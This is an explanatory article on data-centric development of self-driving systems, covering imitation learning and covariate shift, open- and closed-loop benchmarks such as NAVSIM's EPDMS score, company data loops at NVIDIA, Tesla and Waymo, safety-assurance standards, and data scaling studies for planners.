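# Data-centric development of autonomous driving and what it changes for safety assurance

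## What data-centric development of driving systems means

Data-centric development improves a machine-learning system mainly by changing its data, while the design of the model stays largely fixed. In model-centric development, engineers mainly change the model or the training method instead. For self-driving cars, the data are mostly recordings of people driving, and data-centric work means deciding what to record, which recordings to train on, how to label them, what to add from simulation and what to set aside for testing. A common claim is that this work now matters more than the neural network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a driving system works, how it learns and how engineers score it.

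### From sensors to a planned path

A self-driving car performs three tasks many times a second. Perception turns camera images, and often readings from radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), into a description of the surroundings, including lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking.

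In a modular system, engineers build a separate component for each task, and each component passes a readable result to the next, such as boxes drawn around the vehicles in view. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes this design as easy to interpret and debug. Its planner is usually a large set of hand-written rules, which often cannot handle the variety of real roads. Engineers also tune the components for different goals. They tune a detector for its average accuracy over all objects, though the planner may need only the one van that is about to pull out. The planner also cannot use any information that the perception component leaves out.

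Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor input to planned path. During training, errors in the final plan are used to correct every layer, so perception adapts to what planning needs. Some early systems were black boxes that turned camera images into steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and notes that many current systems keep maps, lists of objects or grids of occupied space inside them, but still count as end-to-end because training ties all of these to the final driving behaviour. This joint training makes it hard to trace a failure to any one part.

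When a rule-based planner takes a left turn badly, an engineer can edit the rule. With a learned planner, a neural network that chooses the path and speed, the engineer can instead change the network, the way it trains, or the examples it trains on.

### Learning by imitation, and drifting off the road

Most learned planners start from imitation learning, which trains a planner to reproduce recorded human driving. Engineers therefore do not have to specify what good driving is. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, they split recordings into moments and pair the sensor data from each moment with the driver's next action. Training then adjusts the planner, a network π, to minimise the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over these pairs, where s is the recorded situation, a is the driver's action, and ℓ measures how far the planner's action π(s) is from a.

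The weakness of these recordings is that they only contain situations a competent driver got into. Suppose the network steers a little too weakly in a bend and the car ends up 20 centimetres to the right of where a person would be. The next camera image shows the lane from an angle that rarely occurs in the recordings, so the next steering command is likely to be a little worse, and the car drifts half a metre out. Each error makes the next more likely, until the car leaves the road. This is called covariate shift. The planner's own mistakes lead it into situations that differ from those it trained on.

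*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes an early NVIDIA network that steered from camera images. Recordings of the human driver alone were not enough to train it, because the car would slowly drift off the road. The team changed the training data by adding images of the road as it would look from a car that was off-centre or pointing the wrong way, so that the network could learn to recover. Some of these images came from extra cameras on the left and right. A later NVIDIA paper, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), describes a similar problem with a small Husky robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off it. The engineers suspected that their altered images had taught the network to correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading, so they added rotated views with matching steering corrections.

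A low error rate on recorded data guarantees little about a long drive, because one mistake can lead to others. Take a planner that errs with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the human expert would also meet. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would make Tε mistakes on average over a drive of T steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives a worst case of T²ε, because a first mistake at step t can spoil every step after it. The chance of that first mistake is at most ε, and it can lead to up to T − t + 1 mistakes, so the sum over the whole drive is about half of T²ε, which is within the bound. At ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. With one error in 10,000 steps, Tε is 0.06 mistakes and T²ε is 36. A real planner need not do nearly that badly, since a small error on a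 wide, straight road often has no consequences.

The 2010 paper's remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the partly trained planner drive, has an expert label the situations it encounters, adds them to the training set, and repeats the process. Under certain conditions, the expected number of mistakes then grows roughly linearly with T. Chen and colleagues note that the method needs an expert available throughout, which is easier to arrange in simulation than on a road.

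Larger networks have not eliminated covariate shift. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a planner called DrivoR, both starting close to the road edge. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road. The version trained by self-play, in which copies of a planner practise together in simulation, slowed down and returned to its lane. Such recoveries come up often in self-play and rarely in logs of expert driving. The comparison is a single illustrated scene, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how common it is. Self-play also changes both the training method and the data, so it is hard to attribute the difference to either one.

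Imitation has another well-known fault, causal confusion, in which the network mistakes a correlation for a cause. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. For many frames the car's speed is zero and the driver is braking, so a network that receives speed as an input may learn to brake because the car is slow. The correlation breaks only when the light turns green, and very few frames show that moment.

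### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a planner's output with a recorded drive that its choices cannot affect. The planner receives the sensor data of one moment and proposes a path, and the test measures how far that path lies from the human driver's. If the plan would have taken the car towards the kerb, the next recorded image still shows it in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test the planner drives, usually in simulation. Its plan moves the car, the next image comes from the new position, and in some simulators the other vehicles react. (The loop here runs between planner and road. The "data loop", the cycle of recording, training and release, is a different thing, although some companies call that closed as well.)

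Open-loop tests take little compute, use real images and can run in parallel over huge datasets. But they miss the failure just described, because the planner never has to recover from anything. They also give low scores to reasonable alternatives. A car could merge into a turning lane now or a few seconds later, for example, but only the recorded driver's choice scores well. Guan and colleagues add that a planner can do well on these tests by relying on the car's own motion and making little use of the cameras.

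In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) ran 83 planners, some rule-based and some learned, through both kinds of test. They found almost no correlation between a planner's average distance from the human path and its closed-loop score.

Closed-loop simulation has its own problems. Artists and engineers build most simulated worlds by hand, the images don't look like real ones, the test must run step by step, and a good result may not carry over to the road. Cao and colleagues built a compromise, released as the benchmark NAVSIM v2. The planner starts from a real recorded moment and proposes four seconds of driving, which a simple simulation carries out and scores. A second round uses images rendered beforehand from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. They show the view from positions around the point the human driver reached, spaced every half metre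 up to two metres to either side and every five metres along the road. The planner makes a new plan from each position, and the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most. The final score is the first-round score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-round scores.

With the second round, the benchmark explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% after one round. This is encouraging, but the closed-loop reference was another simulator, nuPlan, which gives planners the true positions of everything around them and so does not test perception. Three of the nine measures in the score also had to be dropped because nuPlan does not support them.

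### The EPDMS score

The score in NAVSIM v2 is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, call it the standard metric for planners. It combines nine measures, which Cao and colleagues define and which *MORE* (2026) and *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) restate in plain terms:

| Measure | What it checks | Possible values | Role |
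|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | The car causes no collision | 0, ½, 1 | penalty |
| Drivable area (DAC) | The whole car stays on drivable surface | 0, 1 | penalty |
| Driving direction (DDC) | The car does not travel against the traffic | 0, ½, 1 | penalty |
| Traffic light (TLC) | The car does not run a red light | 0, 1 | penalty |
| Time to collision (TTC) | A safe margin remains if everyone holds speed and heading | 0, 1 | weight 5 |
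| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, relative to a safe reference planner | 0 to 1 | weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | The car does not stay far from the lane centre for long | 0, 1 | weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | The plan joins smoothly onto the car's earlier motion | 0, 1 | weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Successive plans agree with each other | 0, 1 | weight 2 |

The four penalties multiply a weighted average of the other five:

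EPDMS = (NC × DAC × DDC × TLC) × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

A planner that breaks no rule, keeps a safe margin and drives smoothly, but covers only 60% of the reference planner's distance, scores 0.875, which papers usually print as 87.5. All four of its penalties are 1, and its weighted average is (5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16. If the same plan hits a pedestrian through the car's own fault, NC and the whole score fall to 0. If it hits a traffic cone instead, NC is ½ and the score is 0.4375.

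*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that because the penalties are multiplied, good results on other measures cannot offset them, while the averaged measures can compensate for one another. For example, a comfortable ride can make up for poor progress. The formula therefore penalizes a collision far more than excessive caution, and a car that broke no rule, drove smoothly and made no progress would still score 11/16, or about 0.69.

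Before the score is calculated, the planner gets full marks on any measure where the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. Cao and colleagues added this filter because labels are sometimes wrong and because people sometimes have good reason to bend a rule, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. In one of their scenes, a truck hid a turn signal and the dataset listed the light as red, although the surrounding video showed it was green. The filter also excuses a planner that runs a red light if the human actually ran it too.

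EPDMS scores are not always comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports scores from an earlier version of the official code, before a fix to this filter. The number of rounds also varies. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), scores on navtest, one of the benchmark's test sets, come from the first round alone. These scores therefore don't measure recovery from drift.

### Where the term comes from

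The phrase "data-centric AI" spread after 2021, when Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and founder of the computer-vision company Landing AI, began to campaign for the approach. Ng and colleagues use the phrase for a separate discipline in which engineers systematically work on the data that go into an AI system. They also launched a competition in which entrants could improve performance only by working on the dataset.

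Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, turned the slogan into a map of tasks. Their dividing line is what stays still. Model-centric researchers look for better models and keep the data largely unchanged, and data-centric researchers improve the data with the model relatively fixed. They separate both from "data-driven" work, which uses data to guide decisions but typically still centres on the model. They then sort data-centric work by three goals:

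- Training data development covers collecting, labelling, cleaning, thinning out and augmenting the examples a model learns from. NVIDIA's shifted road images belong here.
- Inference data development covers the inputs a model receives after training, above all test sets, including ones that deliberately differ from the training data. For driving, that means building the test scenes.
- Data maintenance covers understanding, checking, storing and retrieving data over time.

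Li and colleagues carried the idea over to driving in a survey of 2024.

Zha and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-3 as evidence that data matter, because it made only minor changes to GPT-2's architecture and was trained on a much larger, high-quality dataset. But GPT-3 also had more than a hundred times as many weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which weakens the example. Dimlioglu and colleagues held the model fixed, training one planner, Hydra-MDP, on different selections of recorded clips. When they added 4,000 ten-second clips to the same starting set, the planner's EPDMS on navtest was 80.4 with randomly chosen clips and 84.3 with clips chosen by their method.

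A result like that shows that the choice of data matters for one model. Showing that data matter more than architecture would require a comparison that varies both. Zha and colleagues do not claim that they do. They describe the data-centric and model-centric approaches as complementary and expect data and models to evolve by turns. The approaches also overlap in practice, for instance when a generative model produces new training images.

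### Safety terms and the missing specification

Much of the interest in driving data comes from the long tail, the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare. Most recorded driving is uneventful lane-following, while dangerous moments are scarce, differ from one another and are too risky to stage on real roads. An enormous number of training hours can therefore include a given hazard only a few times or not at all.

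Safety engineers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Within that domain, they verify the system by checking whether it meets its stated requirements, and validate it by checking whether it is fit for its intended use. A system can meet every requirement and still fail validation, because the requirements may be incomplete. The safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

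All of this assumes that somebody has written down what the system should do. A rule-based planner might have an instruction to stop before the line when the light is red. A reviewer can read the instruction, trace it to the hazard it guards against and test the code against it. The instruction applies to every red light, including those nobody has recorded. A planner trained by imitation contains no such instruction. It learns from thousands of recorded approaches to red lights in which people stopped, and perhaps a few in which they did not. Its behaviour at a red light comes largely from those examples, so the dataset partly serves as a specification.

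A training set is a poor substitute for a specification, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which assesses ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers refine complete safety requirements step by step into software, checking each refinement against its specification. A training set contains finitely many examples, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. Successful training does not count as verification either, because a trained model agrees with its training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. That agreement does not show how the model behaves on other inputs.

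Benchmarks provide only some of the missing safety evidence. Guan and colleagues find that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end planners still consists mostly of benchmark results, with formal verification much less developed. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposes a more modest step for cases where engineers cannot specify the behaviour in detail. They can still specify the data, then check what they gathered against that specification. The paper recommends that the standard require training-set specifications and measures of coverage, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI safety in road vehicles, now deals with requirements for data. For example, engineers can check that a training set includes night-time red lights in rain by counting the examples, but they have to test the trained planner to find out whether it stops at them.

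## The data loop and how the surveys describe it

If a training set partly serves as a specification, the people who choose its contents are partly writing that specification. Companies change the dataset whenever they find something their cars do badly, repeating a cycle of recording, selecting, labelling, training, testing and releasing. This cycle is the data loop, which companies also call a data engine or a data flywheel. Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the loops that NVIDIA, Tesla and other developers had described, and found that they usually follow the same seven steps.

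### Seven steps from recording to release

Take a company whose cars brake late at red lights in heavy rain. Its loop would run like this:

1. Acquisition. Test cars or customers' cars record camera images, position, speed and the driver's controls, and in some fleets radar and lidar as well.
2. Storage. Engineers upload the recordings and index them by place, time, speed and weather, so that they can search for junctions in the rain.
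3. Selection and preprocessing. They pick out the small share worth using, since most new recordings resemble old ones.
4. Labelling. People or programs mark vehicles, lanes and traffic lights. A checker compares the marks with written requirements and sends failures back for another round. A planner that learns by imitation already has its target, the driver's own path, but perception and test scoring still need these marks.
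5. Training. Engineers retrain the model on the changed dataset.
6. Simulation and validation. They try the new version in simulation and then on real roads.
7. Deployment. They send it to the cars, often over the air, and the cars begin recording again.

Labelling is much slower than recording. *Inside NVIDIA's AI Infrastructure for Self-Driving Cars* (Farabet, 2019) reports that NVIDIA, which ran its loop on a platform called MagLev, had 30 recording cars with 12 cameras each and more than 1,500 people who labelled and checked about a million images a month. At 30 frames a second, one of those cars records more than a million images in an hour. Almost everything the cars record therefore goes unlabelled, and what the network learns from depends on the selection step.

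### Development, release and a tunnel

Li and colleagues found that some companies run one loop for the data and another for the model, while others run a large loop during development and a smaller one after release. The survey's worked example is of the second kind. During development, engineers mix real recordings with scenes from a generative model, label them, and then train, test and release the system. After release, they look for cases the system got wrong and use them to prepare the next version.

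Suppose the released system drives badly in tunnels. Engineers type descriptions of tunnel driving into the generative model, which produces many tunnel scenes. They add these scenes to the original data for simulation, testing and retraining, then release an improved version.

Li and colleagues call this an empirical study, but they report no measurements, so it does not show that the generated tunnel scenes helped. It also leaves out how the failures are diagnosed. Somebody has to notice that they have tunnels in common, and the real cause might be a sudden change from bright to dark, which also happens under bridges. If engineers test the new version on the same generated scenes they trained it on, it may pass because of that overlap, which is a form of data leakage. Recordings from real tunnels, kept out of training, would be a better check.

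The survey also uses "closed-loop" both for this cycle and for training in which the planner itself drives. A company that collected clips from its cars and retrained by imitation alone would have a closed data loop but no closed-loop training.

### Three generations of public datasets

Few researchers outside the companies have a fleet, so most start from public recordings. Li and colleagues sort these into three generations:

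- The first began in 2012 with KITTI, recorded in and around the German city of Karlsruhe. It and Cityscapes mainly served research on perception.
- The second includes nuScenes, the Waymo dataset and Argoverse. These added more sensors, detailed maps and the paths of other road users, which made them useful for prediction and planning. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and seven times as many object annotations as KITTI.
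- The third, which they date to about 2024, connects driving scenes with language. DriveLM, for example, attaches chains of questions and answers that are meant to imitate a driver's reasoning.

Newer datasets do not necessarily cover more conditions. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of weather and three times of day for Mapillary, from 2016, but only two kinds of weather and one time of day for Argoverse 2, from 2022. The survey covers 265 datasets and also analyses label quality and how geography and bad conditions affect driving systems. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues argue for a standard annotation process, since a label such as "vehicle" is of limited use across datasets if each team draws its boxes differently.

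### How a fleet finds rare events

Engineers using MagLev had three ways to find recordings worth labelling. They could query the metadata, for example to find every junction passed in rain. They could have people watch videos and mark interesting stretches, which Farabet called a fallback for special scenarios. Or they could use active learning, running the current network over unlabelled recordings and labelling the images on which it was least certain.

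To measure that uncertainty, NVIDIA trained several networks on the same task. The networks tend to agree on images that resemble their training data and disagree on others, so the images they disagree on are worth labelling. Farabet showed an object detector that stopped improving when engineers added random images and improved again when they added images chosen by active learning. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the method gave competitive results with about a quarter of the training data. Both results are for image recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about planners.

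Tesla can search much more driving because its customers do the recording. Its main tool is the trigger, a rule in the car's software for when to save a clip. Engineers who want examples of vehicles cutting in, for instance, could have every car save the ten seconds around each moment when another vehicle crosses into its lane. These clips arrive partly labelled because the later frames show that the vehicle cut in, and the network can learn from the earlier frames what precedes a cut-in.

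Another tool is shadow mode, in which the car runs a planner without letting it steer and logs where the planner and the human driver disagree. This amounts to an open-loop test in live traffic. Li and colleagues instead use the term to mean searching across many cars for scenes that resemble a known failure, and they cite a paper about managing fleets of electric taxis for it.

As the surveys describe Tesla's process, a car saves about a minute of sensor data when it detects an unusual case. Models or human experts extract the features of the scene, and other cars then look for similar scenes. Engineers also retrieve similar clips from the existing database, write a test that recreates the scene, label the clips and build a new version of the training set. This process can turn a single unusual event into thousands of examples.

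More recent company statements suggest that Tesla still works this way. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said that the fleet produces 500 years of driving data every day and described triggers that capture rare cases, according to a vendor's blog post, EVBase's *Tesla Unveils Advanced AI and Simulation Tools to Accelerate Full Self-Driving*. In its June 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), Tesla attributes better handling of traffic lights to training on hard examples from the fleet. It also collected rare events from the fleet to train on unusual objects that hang or lean into the car's path. But in the same release Tesla upgraded the reinforcement-learning stage, which trains the network by rewarding good driving, and the part of the network that processes images, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came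 from the data.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, now relies less on human driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the planner in simulation, using rewards and penalties from a critic, a model that judges driving. In the outer loop, the critic flags poor driving in logs of driverless trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained planner in simulation, using the critic to check that the problem is fixed, and releases the planner once the company's safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The full critic is too large to review hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains a smaller one to copy its judgements.

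This resembles DAgger, with the critic and the generated alternatives in place of the expert. The logs contain the system's own near-misses and awkward positions, and Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or manual driving can replace these logs.

Waymo's account gives no figures for how much poor driving its critic catches or misses. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, connects the account to an effort to rebuild trust after Waymo cars killed pets. Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model, so they may share its errors. If that model mistakes a flooded road for wet asphalt, the driver may enter the water and the critic may not flag the mistake. NVIDIA offers its 2026 model Alpamayo 2 Super as a critic, a data engine and a teacher for other planners, and a developer who used it for all three would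 run the same risk. Waymo does, however, keep some separate checks, including a layer in the car that verifies each planned path before the car follows it.

### What the collection misses

A trigger saves only the kinds of events its author anticipated. A rule for hard braking will save data when a car stops sharply behind a fallen ladder, but not when it drives over the ladder at full speed. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, point out that rules about risky scenes cover only known kinds of danger, whether engineers write the rules or a model learns them from past failures.

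Measuring uncertainty can help with the unknown kinds of situation. Zhou and colleagues simulated 300 versions of a left turn across traffic and gave their planner a lot of training data for some versions and none for others. An ordinary planner finished 96.6% of all test drives without a collision, but 94.0% in the cases where the data left it least sure what other cars would do. Their planner used several prediction networks and chose the action with the best worst-case outcome across them. With two networks it was safe in 99.2% of drives, and with five it was safe in all of them. In the uncertain cases it drove at 1.6 metres a second, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary planner. Disagreement between networks therefore picked out situations with too little data, at least at one simulated junction.

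Active learning that relies on disagreement between networks would miss a mistake they all share. Suppose every recording in the training set comes from places where a flashing red light means "stop, then go", and the car enters a region where it means "stay stopped" because a train is coming. The networks would agree on the wrong meaning, so active learning would not select the scene. If the train is late, nobody brakes hard and no trigger fires. Shadow mode would catch the mistake only if a human driver is at the wheel and waits.

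The search for similar cases has a related limit, because it works only if the network represents the feature that matters. If a network barely distinguishes a police officer waving traffic on from a pedestrian waving to a friend, a search for more clips like the first will also return many like the second.

Human takeovers are a useful signal because they don't depend on the network's own confidence, but they are noisy. A driver may take over out of impatience or to change the route, and an inattentive driver may not take over when needed. Tesla now asks drivers to select a reason after they take over, which helps with the first problem but not the second.

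Companies may also not know how often a condition comes up. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, evidence compiled to win approval in Europe, that it cannot currently break down its fleet-wide driving data by weather, time of day, traffic density or complexity of the situation. It can count crashes per mile on motorways, but its fleet studies cannot give the crash rate per mile driven in rain. Separate tests on fixed routes in six European cities do record weather and time of day, but on a far smaller scale. Without knowing how much driving happens in rain, a company with many rainy clips cannot tell whether the system is bad in rain or people simply drive in it a lot.

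### How the later surveys divide the work

The surveys overlap, but each organises the field around a different part of the loop.

| Survey | What it organises | Main part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (January 2024) | Datasets by generation, and company pipelines | The whole cycle |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | 265 datasets by sensors, size, task and conditions | Recording and labelling |
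| Yang and colleagues (July 2026) | Methods that refine a planner after imitation, by kind of feedback | Training |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | Training as three layers: data, strategy and platform | Selection, training and infrastructure |

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, treat data as one of three things that jointly limit a system. The other two are the learning strategy and the platform, meaning the computing and software that support training. For data, they argue for a shift from quantity to value, and they define the value of a scenario s as:

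V(s) = w_r·R(s) + w_u·U(s) + w_d·D(s)

R is the physical danger, U is the model's uncertainty, D is how far the scenario lies from the existing training data, and the w terms are weights. A cyclist swerving in daylight might have R = 0.9, U = 0.2 and D = 0.1, and an empty road in strange light might have R = 0.1, U = 0.7 and D = 0.8. If all the weights are 1, the empty road scores 1.6 and the cyclist 1.2. If danger counts three times as much, the cyclist scores 3.0 and the empty road 1.8. The ranking depends on the weights, which the formula makes explicit but does not set. A confident mistake in an ordinary-looking scene where nothing happened scores low on all three terms, so it would stay near the bottom of the list whatever the weights.

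Value in this sense also changes as the model improves, because more copies of a scene add little once the planner handles it with confidence. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend linking each version of the model to the exact data behind it, so that engineers can trace a gain or loss to the clips they added or removed. MagLev already tracked versions of datasets and models in 2019.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, cover what happens after a planner has learned by imitation. They sort the methods into four families by the feedback that each uses:

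- In distillation, a stronger model shows the planner what it should have done.
- In preference-based methods, the planner learns from pairs of behaviours, one better than the other. One method, TakeAD, builds such pairs from moments when an expert took over.
- In reinforcement learning, it receives a numerical reward for its own drives, often in simulation.
- In test-time refinement, the network stays fixed, and a separate checker picks the best of several plans while the car is driving.

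The survey shows why it can be hard to classify an improvement as data-centric or model-centric. A log of takeovers is data, but plain imitation learning can't use the rejected behaviour in the log, so engineers also have to change the training method to learn from it.

### Mileage, trust and the claimed consensus

Li and colleagues write that solving the long tail would take data from more than 1,000 billion of "driving mileage", presumably miles, and cite Zhou and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain the figure. Zhou and colleagues write only that nobody can list all the rare cases even after millions of miles of testing, and cite *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The report estimates that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Other published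 estimates are also well below a trillion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 5 billion miles from RAND, 30 billion from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo, each for a different degree of improvement over human drivers.

All of these figures concern testing. They are estimates of how far a car must drive before its low crash rate is unlikely to be luck. The amount of driving needed for training depends on what the recordings contain, and a million miles of empty motorway may be less useful than a hundred good clips of roadworks. Mileage is also less of an obstacle than it was. If Tesla's cars do produce 500 years of driving a day, then at an average of 30 miles an hour they cover a trillion miles in about 21 years. Tesla still uses triggers because it could not label or train on all of that driving.

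Li and colleagues discuss trust in terms of privacy and explainability. They want companies to be open about the data they collect and to let people delete it, and they see a model's ability to explain its decisions as the key to trusting it. They offer no method for verifying that a system is safe. An explanation covers one decision at a time, so a planner could explain each choice fluently and still run one red light in ten thousand. Their loop includes a validation step, but they don't say what result should stop a release. Waymo does name a condition for release, the absence of unreasonable risk, but its account of the loop gives no threshold.

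The survey's largest claim is that academia and industry agree that data-centric technology is the key to better performance. The survey cites no poll of researchers and no experiment that compares better data with a better model. Most of its evidence on industry comes from keynote talks in which companies present their own pipelines, and one of its authors works on driving systems at the carmaker BYD. The claim could still be true, and the companies' investment in triggers and critics shows that they think data matter a great deal. But this doesn't establish a consensus that data are the key, and Xu and colleagues, writing two years later, attribute a system's success to how well its data, training strategy and platform work together.

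Waymo disagrees more openly, rejecting the idea that more data and smarter models offer a shortcut. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying these cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. By then the company had driven 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo has a commercial reason to take this position because, as Axios notes, a long and expensive race would reward its head start, while a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up.

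## Deciding whether to spend on more data, better data or a larger model

The claim that data matter more than architecture doesn't specify how much data or which change to the model, so no experiment could contradict it. A testable version is that a team with a working planner and a fixed budget will remove more closed-loop failures by spending the budget on data than on the model, whichever planner it starts with and however much data it already has.

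The team could record more of the usual driving, or collect a mix with more of the situations the planner handles badly. It could also train a larger network, or change the network's design or training objective. None of the studies below estimates the cost of all these options. Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate performance to the amount of data, model size or computing power. The simplest is a power law, E = β·D^c, where E is the error, D is the amount of data and c is a negative number. Each doubling of D multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^c, so the absolute gains shrink as the dataset grows.

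### Three large scaling studies

Three teams with access to company data have fitted such curves for planners. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used ONE-Drive, a dataset recorded with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) worked at NVIDIA on *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked at Waymo on *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. In the table, N is the number of model weights and C is the amount of computation used for training.

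| | Zheng and colleagues | Naumann and colleagues | Baniodeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 to 4 million short drives, about 30,000 hours | 16 to 8,192 hours | 447,000 hours, cut into 541 million overlapping examples |
| Planner's input | Seven cameras and lidar | One front camera | Road lines, traffic lights and positions of road users, extracted beforehand |
| Model | One design, one size | 18.4 or 31.5 million weights | 84 models, 0.9 to 118 million weights |
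| Open-loop measure | Average distance from the human path | Distance from the human path after 3 seconds | Training loss, then distance from the recorded paths |
| Fitted law | Error ∝ D^−0.188 | Error = 1.358·D^−0.396 + 0.543 (largest error set to 1) | Best N ∝ C^0.63, best D ∝ C^0.44 |
| Closed-loop result | Safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 drives | No gain beyond 256 hours | Failures keep falling |

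### More driving or different driving

The average error in Zheng and colleagues' open-loop test falls as a power of dataset size, with an exponent of −0.188, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 12% and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. They trained every model until it stopped improving, which took 600,000 steps on the smallest dataset and 31 million on the largest. A team that follows this curve therefore pays for much more training as well as more recording.

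For the closed-loop test, Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in 3D and let the planner drive through them. Scores for efficiency and navigation rose steadily with more data, while those for safety and comfort rose quickly at first and then more slowly. They suggest that once a planned path is close to the human's, bringing it closer rarely changes whether the car is safe.

The contrast with the open-loop result may be smaller than it looks. The paper plots open-loop error with both axes logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line. It plots closed-loop scores with a linear vertical axis, on which the same power law would also appear to flatten, its slope falling to about a third of its initial value over the range of dataset sizes. The two tests also used different scenes, as the paper acknowledges.

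Their evidence for changing the mix comes from two rare kinds of lane change and merge that the planner handled badly. They kept the training set at 2 million drives and raised the number of examples of each kind:

| Scenario | Examples in training | Average open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change near a side road | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Side road onto a main road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

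About 17,000 extra clips, less than 1% of the training set, cut the error on the first scenario by a third. If that scenario followed the general law, getting the same cut by adding data indiscriminately would take a dataset about eight times as large. This comparison is indirect because the study didn't include a matching experiment with random clips. It also reports errors only for the two boosted scenarios, so the effect on the drives that the extra clips replaced is unknown. All the errors were measured in open loop.

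More ordinary driving data can also help with rare situations. Zheng and colleagues removed two kinds of scenario from training, one of which was steering around an obstacle at motorway speed. With 50,000 training drives, the planner did much worse on these than on similar scenarios it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the planner did better on the motorway obstacle than on some familiar scenarios. The researchers attribute this to the planner combining fast driving with steering around obstacles at low speed, both of which were in the data. So the case for targeted collection is strongest for situations the planner cannot handle by combining what it learned from common ones.

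### Pricing the next percent

NVIDIA's study comes closest to a price list. Naumann and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate how much more driving their smaller model would need to improve on its result at 8,192 hours. Suppose an hour of driving costs $100 to record, store and process (an invented price), and that 30 cars each record for eight hours a day:

| Cut in final error | Extra driving | Cost | Cost of each further percentage point | Time for 30 cars |
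|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | 17 days |
| 3% | 29,000 hours | $2.9 million | $1.25 million | 4 months |
| 5% | 273,000 hours | $27.3 million | $12.2 million | 3 years |

Each further improvement takes so much more data because the fitted law includes a constant error of 0.543 that more data cannot remove. At 8,192 hours, the total error is 0.581, so more data could remove only about 0.038. If the curve is right, even unlimited driving data would reduce this model's error by less than 7%.

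The true prices are probably higher, because the fitted curve can underestimate how much data is needed. When the team fitted it to runs of up to 2,048 hours of data, the curve predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that actually took 8,192 hours. For turns, it predicted 2,789 hours for a result that also took 8,192.

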